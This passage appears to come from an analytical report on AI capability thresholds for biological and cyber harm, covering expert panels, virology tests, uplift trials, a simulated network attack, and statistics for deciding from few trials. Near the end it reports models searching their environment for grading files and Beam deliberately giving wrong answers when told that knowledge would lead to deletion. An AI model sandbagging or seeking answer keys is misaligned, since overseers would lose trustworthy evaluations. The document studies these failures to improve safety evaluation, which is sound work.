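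Some of the answers were odd. One expert put a factor at a third of the baseline the researchers had supplied, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would expect if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged only 0.38, and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. An organiser can catch answers like these between rounds and ask whether the expert meant them.

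### Language models as simulated experts

Covering nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In the one scenario that people also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. However, their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as theirs. A developer using the simulated panel could easily have judged a model to be below a threshold when the human panel would have put it above.

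The study's results by attack stage appear to come from the simulated experts. They suggest AI helps most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and carrying out the final damage. A more detailed breakdown also includes spreading through the network and gaining higher access rights. The pattern was inconsistent, and in some scenarios AI seemed to reduce the chance of getting in. These results are useful for deciding what to ask human experts about next, but too uncertain to base a threshold on.

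Expected harm from espionage by top government hackers, and from ransomware against large companies, also fell below the baseline when the attackers had the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts did say that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way. But the researchers suspect that part of the drop came from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. The formula for the average of a quantity uses the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

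*average = (a + 4m + b) / 6*

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 2 but could be anywhere from 1 to 20, with an average of 4.8. A simulated expert then says AI raises the most likely value to 3, with a range of 2 to 4. The average is now 3, so the risk appears to fall by more than a third even though the expert thinks AI increases it. A developer can avoid this by asking for the change from the baseline, or by rejecting a narrower range unless the expert explains what removed the uncertainty.

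Five personas played by one model are also closer to one opinion than to five, and the simulated experts disagreed less than the humans did. The researchers had a cybersecurity expert review all the simulated estimates for implausible values, which helps catch obvious errors but not a consistent lean towards low numbers. I would use simulated experts to practise the questions, look for missing arguments and find the factors that affect the total most, then have people estimate those factors.

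### Forecasts of biological risk and how they turned out

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. The participants then considered how 13 hypothetical AI abilities would change the risk. Assuming that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

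Most participants expected AI to match that team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards around the forecast would have been at least five years late. The institute recruited its experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity. A panel of AI specialists might have predicted the timing better, although AI progress has surprised many of them too.

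The condition has now been met, but when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel after o3's result, the median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the original experts had forecast in that case. The later panel may have been less worried, or may have assumed that safeguards would improve. The ability may also have seemed more alarming as a hypothetical, when people imagined a much more advanced AI reaching it in the 2030s. The institute would have to ask the original experts again to tell these explanations apart.

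Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel again after the laboratory trial, and 65 of the 77 members answered. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave different results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of beginners with chatbots finished the tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did.

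A developer needs this kind of curve to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold. If a regulator would accept an annual risk of 0.5%, a straight line between the panel's answers puts the threshold at the point where about 15% of aided beginners finish. An evaluator could then run the trial and compare the result with that figure.

Righetti proposes a threshold that would be crossed if both a randomised trial showed that AI enables an additional 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and expert judges found AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Righetti estimates that crossing it would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group from 0.15% to 1%. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the analysis gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Because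 they had seen Righetti's reasoning, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

These estimates differ greatly in how much a gain in skill raises the risk. Righetti expects the risk to rise almost sevenfold after a 10-point gain, while the other panel expected it to roughly double after a 20-point gain. The two are not directly comparable, because synthesising influenza is harder than the tasks in the laboratory trial and Righetti also assumes that AI helps with planning. A developer that took its curve from one source and its test from the other could set the threshold far too high or too low.

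Whether an estimate meets a harm threshold can also depend on the choice of median or mean. Righetti's central estimate is 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which Righetti says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or roughly $50 billion at the same value per death.

### Where expert estimates are weakest

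Panels are small because few people have the knowledge and the time. Even the larger cyber panel had only nine people, and the two cyber studies were not fully independent. At least three of the pilot's named participants are co-authors of the later study, and one of the pilot's authors also took part as an expert. Organisers can report how the result changes when they leave out each expert in turn, and another team can repeat the exercise with different people. If leaving out one expert changes the verdict, the developer should treat the result as unclear and apply its rule for unclear results.

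Secrecy is harder to deal with because some specialists know things from intelligence work that they can't share, and detailed reasons for a biological estimate could help an attacker. Cyber estimates are also less reliable because victims often hide attacks and criminals rarely describe their failures. A government could run a panel of experts with security clearances and publish its questions, estimates and method while keeping the reasons in a restricted record. Outsiders would have to trust the people who can read that record, but they could compare the panel's numbers with those of an open panel.

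Developers may also influence the result if they pay the panel, choose its members or decide which test results it sees. One remedy is to ask experts about hypothetical models that can solve tasks of a given difficulty, as both cyber studies did. The answers then apply to every company's models, and the experts don't have to judge a product their funder is about to launch. An independent body should still choose the panel, and each member should disclose any work for developers.

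A panel that disagrees widely is still useful, because the experts' reasons show which measurement would help most. Until someone makes that measurement, the developer still needs a rule, such as a promise to act if at least a quarter of the panel thinks the harm would exceed the limit. In the extortion example, two of the five experts think it would, so the developer would have to act even though the median estimate is only half the limit.

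The hardest problem is the lack of past events to check estimates against. Righetti notes that specialists have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism even with similar models. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, so whether such an attack happened depends on whether those count. Survey organisers should include precise questions that will have answers within a year, such as the result of a planned trial. Poor results on these questions are a good reason to trust an expert's other estimates less, though an expert who does well may still be wrong about epidemics.

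### Making an expert number auditable

To check an expert's estimate, a reader needs the exact question the expert was asked, including the attacker, the baseline and what counts as success. The reader also needs to know how the organiser chose the panel, how many people declined to join, and which members have worked for an AI developer.

The developer should publish each expert's estimates from both rounds, with ranges and reasons, withholding names where necessary. Murray and colleagues published each expert's best guesses from both rounds, although not every estimate has a written reason. Readers can therefore see that the average for the hardest puzzle falls between two groups of experts who disagree. The developer should also publish its rules for excluding answers and combining the rest before the panel meets. This matters most for small panels, where removing two people can change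 the verdict.

A reader should also be able to recalculate the result with a different pooling rule or without a particular expert's estimates. Righetti published the model behind the bioterrorism estimates as an online calculator, so people who disagree with an assumption can enter their own and see whether the conclusion changes.

Finally, an expert estimate needs a date and a list of events that would make the developer consult the experts again, such as a new trial result or a model that solves every task the panel considered. For the virology estimate, o3's result in April 2025 would have been one.

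## Finding the line by experiment

A panel's curve relating beginners' success to outbreak risk is useful only once somebody has measured how many beginners succeed. Experiments that could measure this vary in cost and in how closely they resemble the harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes three common approaches. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests an ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill. A threat simulation has people carry out a large part of an attack in harmless form, some with the model and some without it. The relative assessment is the cheapest, and it is often enough for a weaker model. The developer of the most capable model needs one of the other two, because there is no stronger model already judged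 safe to compare it with.

### What makes a good indicator

Murray and colleagues require an indicator to be unsaturated, to be accepted by other researchers, and to have tasks that resemble part of the attack. Acceptance is the hardest criterion to apply. Murray and colleagues judge it by citations and places on leaderboards, which show that a test is popular. Anterola and colleagues ask for independent replication, which is a better standard because researchers also cite tests for being convenient.

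Tests can become saturated quickly. Models now score about 93% on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that the malware panel used. Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. CyberGym tests whether models can write working demonstrations of real software flaws. On its full set of 1,507 tasks, the best score that Anterola and colleagues cite is about 20%, while OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset with its own test setup. The 20% comes from 2025, so part of the gap may reflect newer models. But if a threshold is set at "50% on CyberGym" without naming the tasks and the setup, the same model could land above or below it depending on which are used.

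### Experts and models on the same virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well someone can plan virology experiments and work out why they failed. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, built it from questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Many include images, and none covers openly hazardous material.

A score on such a test means little without a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same questions. Anthropic used one such baseline, the experts' average of 22.1%, as a passing mark. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, those experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities.

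That sounds low for experts, but the scoring is strict. In the multiple-response format, each question lists several statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out all the correct ones and none of the others. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If those judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right about 22% of the time:

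*0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22*

With 88% accuracy per statement, the score would be 53%. A model that scores more than twice as high as the experts may therefore be making about half as many mistakes, which is impressive but less dramatic than the scores alone make it look.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the full set of 322 questions. It scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. The most recent scores, published in November, come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares 13 models on the 107 text-only questions from a revised version of the test. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions. GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, came first with 56.4%, and Reflection AI's model, Beam, scored 52%. GLM-5.2's higher score doesn't show that it is better at virology than GPT-5.5, because the second test leaves out the images.

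The test does reasonably well on the first criterion, since the best score is far from 100%. A SecureBio researcher says in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that many other biology tests are "pretty much saturated". But the top six models in Reflection AI's comparison are within six percentage points of one another, so the test may soon stop distinguishing between them.

The human baseline is no longer useful as a threshold. By Anterola and colleagues' approximate figures, GPT-4o scored about 30% in 2024, so it and every leading model since would have crossed a threshold set at the experts' average. Leading models have now passed the highest expert score too. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists assessing models that exceed all human experts as one of the field's most pressing problems. Checking whether such models are better than an expert no longer distinguishes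 them, though a developer can still compare them with each other.

The evidence that the test is valid is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI have all used it, and outside teams can get similar scores from it. But this doesn't show that people do better in a laboratory when a high-scoring model helps them, which is the evidence needed to set a threshold for uplift. The test is also only partly relevant, because it covers practical knowledge of virology but not how to obtain materials or release an agent.

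### From answering questions to doing the work

A model that beats experts on these questions can probably diagnose a well-described laboratory problem. But the question writers have already picked out the relevant details. A beginner at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to tell the model, recognise which part of the answer matters and carry out that part by hand.

Tests in which a model uses software tools to complete a task come a little closer to the work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared models with biologists who had PhDs, at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years in coding. The best models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but results were mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity.

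Most of this work still happens on a computer. In one task, a model has to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a supplier could make and a scientist could join together. Beam solved each of the ten versions at least once in three attempts. Reflection AI points out that passing the automated checks doesn't establish that a supplier would accept the order or that the fragments would join in a laboratory. To find out whether a model helps people finish the work, researchers have to give the model to some people and not to others.

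### Controlled uplift trials

In a controlled uplift trial, researchers divide similar people at random into two groups and give them the same task, with the same time limit and scoring. One group can use the model, and the other has only the baseline tools. Random assignment matters because volunteers who choose to work with a model may already be more skilled or more motivated. Ideally, the people who score the results don't know who had the model.

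Anthropic set a threshold for its trials in advance, requiring a score at least twice as high with the model as without it. This is far more specific than "significant" uplift, a term that Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says developers still have to interpret for themselves. But the threshold leaves a lot undecided, as applying it to other trials shows.

RAND, an American research institute, published an early red-team trial in 2024. Participants played attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet, and a control group with only the internet. Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were. The models tested are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

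Even then, the study couldn't have settled a "2 times" threshold. The researchers rated whole plans for viability, and a plan with twice the rating doesn't have twice the chance of working. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't show how large an effect the study might have missed.

In Anthropic's trials, small groups produced laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Groups using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Both figures are below the threshold, but Anterola and colleagues note that they came without confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

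This matters when the result is 1.97. Suppose the control group averaged 30 points out of 100. The group with the model would then have averaged 59.1, just short of the 60 needed to double the control group's score. If that group had ten people, one of them scoring nine points more would have raised the average to 60. Any small trial has the same weakness, so a result of 1.97 is not enough to show that the true figure is below 2.

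The ratio also compares scores, but an attacker needs a protocol that works. If a protocol needs 90 points to work, two groups averaging 30 and 60 might both fail to produce a working one. If it needs 50, success might be rare in one group and common in the other, so their success rates would differ by far more than 2 times.

Anthropic did not treat the mark of 2 as decisive. Although Opus 4's result of 1.82 was below it, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached CB-1, the company's threshold for known weapons. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and found that it led to more critical errors. The samples were so small that both the rise towards 2 and the later fall could be due to chance.

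In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the laboratory trial whose result Parry and colleagues' panel had tried to predict. Its main outcome was the share of the 153 novices who finished the core tasks, which was 5.2% with chatbots and 6.6% with only the internet.

The measured ratio is about 0.8, well below 2. But if the two groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to four successes in one and five in the other. With so few successes, a few different outcomes would have changed the ratio greatly. The low success rate also shows that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work.

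Single tasks provide more data. Hong and colleagues estimated that people with chatbots were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with chatbots reducing success, making no difference or more than doubling it, so the trial did not show that they help. Whether such a result counts as crossing the threshold depends on the developer's rule for deciding from limited data.

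The per-task figure raises a further question, which is what has to double. Suppose an attack needs three such tasks in a row, and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4. The chance of completing all three rises by a factor of about 2.7:

*1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7*

A model could thus fall short of "2 times" on each task but reach it for the whole attack. Hong and colleagues found no sign of such a gain in their main outcome, but with nine successes they could hardly have detected one. If the threshold concerns the whole attack, a developer should define the ratio for the whole sequence. The developer should also recruit enough people for some of the control group to succeed.

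This trial also limits what a developer can conclude from the virology scores. When it was run, models could already match virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet novices with chatbots did not clearly benefit. Newer models may help more, and repeating the trial with them would be more useful than testing them on another set of questions.

Reflection AI tested Beam with 20 people who had no degree beyond undergraduate level and no scientific or technical education. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model with downloadable weights; no control group worked without a model. An expert scored the plans against 14 indicators that a working protocol should include.

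The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. That ratio of 16.5 would easily pass a "2 times" threshold, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the ratio falls to about 2.8. Because one participant can change the ratio this much, the threshold should also require a minimum difference between the group averages.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish that, because no participants worked without a model. It does offer some evidence that Beam adds little to what people can already get from Kimi K3, but that baseline will change as other models become available. The very low scores suggest that most participants were far from a usable plan, but they had less training than the people described in most developers' thresholds, who have at least a basic technical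 background.

The one participant who scored high may have known more than the others or been better at asking questions. A few users may get much more from a model than most people do, and the average doesn't show this, so a developer worried about rare attackers should report how many participants passed a dangerous level as well as the mean score.

### A simulated network attack in 32 steps

Cyberattacks are easier to test because a model can attempt the whole thing in a simulation. The 60% success rate in Anterola and colleagues' harm estimate came from The Last Ones, a simulated company network run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues use the network as their main cyber indicator and collected these results:

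| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

By the criteria for a good indicator, this test is more relevant than the virology test, because the score comes from carrying out an attack instead of answering questions about one. But it has less independent support, since UK AISI built the network and Anterola and colleagues say that independent replication has not yet been done. The test still separated the leading models in April, although a model that can finish the attack six times in ten leaves little room before the test saturates.

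The table also shows why a threshold has to specify which result counts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the same number of steps on average, but Mythos Preview finished three times as many attacks. Both models would fall on the same side of a threshold set at 20 steps, but only Mythos Preview would meet one set at five complete attacks in ten attempts.

Published figures for GPT-5.5 vary between two and three complete attacks in ten, and an earlier report gave Mythos Preview three instead of six. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains the Mythos Preview discrepancy by reporting that UK AISI tested two versions of the model and the newer one did better.

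The average of 22 steps may come from the older version. If six of the ten attempts had completed all 32 steps, they would account for 192 of the 220 steps, and the other four would have averaged only seven. That would be odd for a model this strong, since Opus 4.5 averaged 11. If only three attempts had completed the attack, the other seven would have averaged about 18 steps, which is more plausible. A developer that reports a result under a model's public name should therefore state which version it tested.

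### How much computation the model gets

Every result in the table depends on a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Most of the models had 100 million tokens for each attempt, but GPT-4o had 10 million. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A model that never completes the attack with 100 million tokens might do so with more.

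McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, tested models on seven sets of tasks, including software engineering, mathematics and medicine, and gave them far more computation than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, they allowed 5 million tokens, compared with a typical limit of 64,000. They also let models submit repeated answers and summarise their earlier work when it became too long to process at once.

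Larger budgets helped a lot on some tasks and only a little on others. Newer models usually scored higher with the large budgets, solving harder problems and doing so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate progress between generations. A developer that relies on such a test to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last may miss the kind of improvement that matters most to a well-funded attacker.

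McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over a range of budgets. The high end indicates what an attacker with plenty of money could do, and the low end indicates what almost anyone could do. A capability threshold still needs a fixed point on that curve. For example, it could require safeguards if a model completes the attack within 100 million tokens, and a stricter response if the model needs only 10 million.

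Some of the gains depend on feedback. The cyber tests showed the models whether they had succeeded, so they could keep trying when they had not. Such feedback is fairly realistic for an attacker, who can usually tell whether a stolen password works. It is much less realistic in biology, where finding out whether a step worked may take days of laboratory work. A developer should be careful about giving a model the same help in both kinds of test.

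### A practice network and a defended one

A simulated network can make an attack look easier than it is. The Last Ones gives the model a fixed way in and has no security staff to respond to an intrusion. In a defended company, a clumsy attacker can trigger an alert and lose access, but a model in the simulation can be just as clumsy and carry on.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts at individual network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges about avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, but concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

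Models have therefore improved faster at the skills that a simulation without defenders measures than at the skill it leaves out. A high score on The Last Ones is good evidence that a model can link many steps of an attack, but weaker evidence that the attack would succeed against a company with good security. OpenAI's thresholds refer specifically to "hardened" targets.

Practice results don't always overestimate the danger, despite this difference. Many small companies have nobody watching their networks, and an attacker can try thousands of them, so the simulation may be fairly realistic for a threshold about attacks on such companies. A threshold about attacks on hospitals or power companies would require UK AISI or another evaluator to add defenders to the simulation and record how often they catch the model.

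### When a low score is too low

A test measures what evaluators manage to get out of a model. If they elicit its capabilities poorly, the score will be too low, and the developer may conclude that the model is below the threshold when a determined user could get performance well above it.

Refusals are the most obvious cause. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer measures the model's caution along with its knowledge. Leaving refusals out means that each model is scored on a different set of questions, possibly the less sensitive ones. SecureBio also found that, in one task, GPT-5.5 typically submitted a partly correct solution even when it said it wouldn't help.

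A better solution is to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, as OpenAI aims to do in its own tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the planned release and a "railfree" version of this kind. Outside evaluators can test such a version only if the developer gives them access.

Small technical faults can have the same effect. Reflection AI's evaluators noticed that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring software treat correct answers as missing. They removed the sign before scoring. Otherwise, the results would have understated the models' biological knowledge.

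The score also depends on how many attempts are counted. In a task about getting DNA fragments past a supplier's safety screening, Beam's average score was 27.9%, but the best of its three attempts at each sequence averaged 51.6%. The higher figure is more relevant for an attacker who can check the designs with screening software and keep the best one, and the lower figure for an attacker who can't and may have to use the first design.

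OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but OpenAI's own framework treats such results as a lower bound. When the aim is to rule out a capability, it is safer to treat them as a lower bound.

### When a model recognises the test

Better tools won't correct a score if the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Anterola and colleagues raise this as one possible reason for the lower result with Opus 4.6, which might have detected the uplift trial and helped less than it could have. They have no direct evidence that this happened, and chance is at least as good an explanation.

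Reflection AI's tests give some indication of what models notice. During the DNA tasks, Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched their working environment for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers, but found nothing useful. Three models scored perfectly on the fragment task with very different amounts of searching, so searching did not clearly help or hurt. If a model does find the answers this way, its score will be too high.

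In another test, Reflection AI told models that advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion and checked whether they then gave wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Beam did this often enough for the evaluators to measure, though a second model monitoring its output usually caught it. The result shows that a model can score low even when it knows the answers, but because the threat was artificial and explicit, it doesn't show that Beam hid anything in its biology tests.

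Evaluators can look for signs that a model recognises a test by counting how often it mentions being in one. Reflection AI compared Beam's rate in safety tests with the rate in ordinary conversations. Outside the tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, the two rates were about the same. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Reflection AI acknowledges, so a low rate is only mildly reassuring.

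It would help to use more realistic tasks and to check the model's reasoning whenever it fails at a task it managed before. If a new model scores below its predecessor on a dangerous task but above it on harmless tasks that need the same skills, the developer should doubt the result and repeat the test before concluding that the model is safer.

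## Deciding from limited trials whether the line is crossed

Even a realistic test usually produces only a handful of results. UK AISI gave most models ten attempts at its simulated company network, and Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack. This doesn't show that the model can't complete it, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

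A test can fail to show either that a model has reached a threshold or that it hasn't. To show that the model has reached it, a developer needs a result that a model below the threshold would rarely produce, and to rule this out, the developer needs a result that a model at or above the threshold would rarely produce. Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate and a model fails all ten attempts. This doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold, but it doesn't rule that out either, because a model with exactly a 5% success rate would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time.

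### What ten attempts can establish

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval contains the success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. If its true success rate were below this range, the chance of two or more successes would be 2.5% or less, as would the chance of two or fewer if the rate were above it.

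| Result | Models | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 to 0.31 |
| 0 of 15 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 to 0.22 |
| 2 of 10 | GPT-5.5 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| 6 of 10 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.26 to 0.88 |

Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 0.05, but 10 or 15 failures are too few to establish that. The results also don't establish that Mythos Preview is better at the attack than GPT-5.5, because a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six if the two were equally good.

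Ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence takes 59 failures in a row, because that is the first point at which a model with a 5% rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing every time:

*0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048*

Ruling out a success rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence takes 29 trials that all fail. Ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The number of trials needed is about three divided by the rate, which is known as the rule of three.

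The figures of 0.31 and 59 use different conventions, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns against mixing. The 0.31 comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the 59 comes from a one-sided bound, which puts the full 5% at the top. A one-sided bound suits a rule-out because the only worry is that the true rate is too high. Under a one-sided bound, ten failures still allow a rate of up to 0.26. A two-sided interval would require 72 failures instead of 59, so a threshold has to state which convention applies.

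The developer also has to fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise it could restart the count after every success until it got 59 failures in a row, then report only those 59. A model with a 5% success rate would produce such a streak after about 390 attempts on average.

### What counts as one attempt

These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Suppose a developer runs a model ten times on each of six simulated networks. Some networks will be harder than others, so results from the same network will resemble one another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by

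*1 + (attempts per group − 1) × correlation within the group*

With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 60 attempts are equivalent to only about 32 independent ones, and 60 failures would not rule out a 5% rate. If all the attempts use one network, as in UK AISI's test, the developer learns how often the model succeeds against that network but little about others. Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial if a human tester chooses each one after seeing the previous answer. A second trial requires another tester to start from scratch.

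Developers don't all count the same thing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several companies. In these results, OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted different tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, with the number of attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. A 0% from one of these companies therefore can't be compared with a 0% from another. If a developer reports 0% without the number of attempts, there may even have been some successes, because the developer may have rounded down.

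A failure is also weak evidence if a capable model would have failed the same test. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a model already known to have the ability, tested in the same way. For the network attack, a developer could run Mythos Preview alongside the new model. If Mythos Preview finished once in ten attempts instead of about six times, something would probably be wrong with the set-up, and the new model's failures would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The control doesn't help if the new model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms but Mythos Preview does not.

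Another difficulty is that an attacker may keep progress made before a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an older test in which two Gemini models each attempted a four-stage task. Testers started the models at the beginning of each stage ten times, and every attempt failed. The paper calculates how many attempts a model could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning of the task, but only 10 if the model keeps each stage it has completed.

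This matters for cyberattacks because an intruder who fails to reach the file server may still have the stolen password. The larger figure applies only if the attacker loses all progress after each failure. Both figures also assume that the model does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, learns nothing between attempts and has no other route to the goal.

### A trigger that fires after one success

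In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum cyber threshold for all developers. A model would get a number of attempts, fixed in advance, to complete an attack on UK AISI's network, with 100 million tokens per attempt. It would trigger stronger safeguards only if its success rate was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the exact confidence interval was above zero. They chose this rule so that the verdict wouldn't depend on "a single noisy draw".

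This gives no protection against a single lucky attempt, because the lower end is zero only when there are no successes at all. After one success in *n* attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is

*1 − 0.975^(1/n)*

After one success, the lower bound of the interval is 0.25% for ten attempts and 0.0025% for a thousand. It is always above zero, so a single success fires the trigger, as it would if Anterola and colleagues had left the interval out.

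Whether a model sets off the trigger also depends on how many times the developer tests it. A model with a true success rate of 1% would set it off about 10% of the time in 10 attempts, but 63% of the time in 100. If two companies had identical models, the one that tested less would be more likely to avoid the safeguards. And no number of failures could prove that a model is below the threshold, since its true success rate could always be slightly above zero.

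Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly because a fixed rate such as 5% would need a defence. A single completion does prove that a model can sometimes do it, which makes it a good reason to test further. To reach a verdict that doesn't depend on one attempt, the threshold needs a rate above zero, a rule for showing that a model exceeds it and another for ruling it out. The following version uses 5%:

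| Complete attacks | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more in the first 10 attempts | Shown to be above 5% | Full safeguards; testing can stop |
| 12 or more in 124 attempts | Shown to be above 5% | Full safeguards |
| 3 to 11 in 124 attempts | Unresolved | Same safeguards, with the verdict published as unresolved |
| 0 to 2 in 124 attempts | Ruled out | No new safeguards |

Mythos Preview would be over the threshold after ten attempts. GPT-5.5, with two successes, would go on to the other 114 attempts, with provisional safeguards in the meantime. A model that had one lucky success in the first ten attempts could still be cleared if it had no more than one success in the rest.

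A model with a success rate of exactly 5% has about a 3% chance of being mistakenly declared above the threshold and about a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared. A model with a 1% rate would be cleared 87% of the time. A smaller test that required 59 failures in 59 attempts would clear the 1% model only 55% of the time, so the larger test mainly benefits developers of safe models. But the larger test's 124 attempts could use up to 12.4 billion tokens.

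The 5% figure still needs justification. A developer might prefer 1%, because attackers can often retry, and would then need at least 299 attempts to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

When trials don't settle whether a model is above the threshold, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator has to show that the model is above the threshold, the developer benefits from running few tests, because a small trial rarely proves anything. Putting the burden on the developer, as in the rewritten version of Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, reverses that incentive. It also makes sense for the developer to bear the burden because it controls access to the model and most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

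The drawback is that some safe models will face restrictions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation, acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough but can't be certified. Its method would make this more common because it uses a very cautious formula called Hoeffding's inequality. If no attempt succeeds, that formula requires about 600 attempts to rule out a 5% success rate, whereas the exact calculation requires 59. A regulator can therefore avoid many of these unnecessary restrictions by using the exact calculation.

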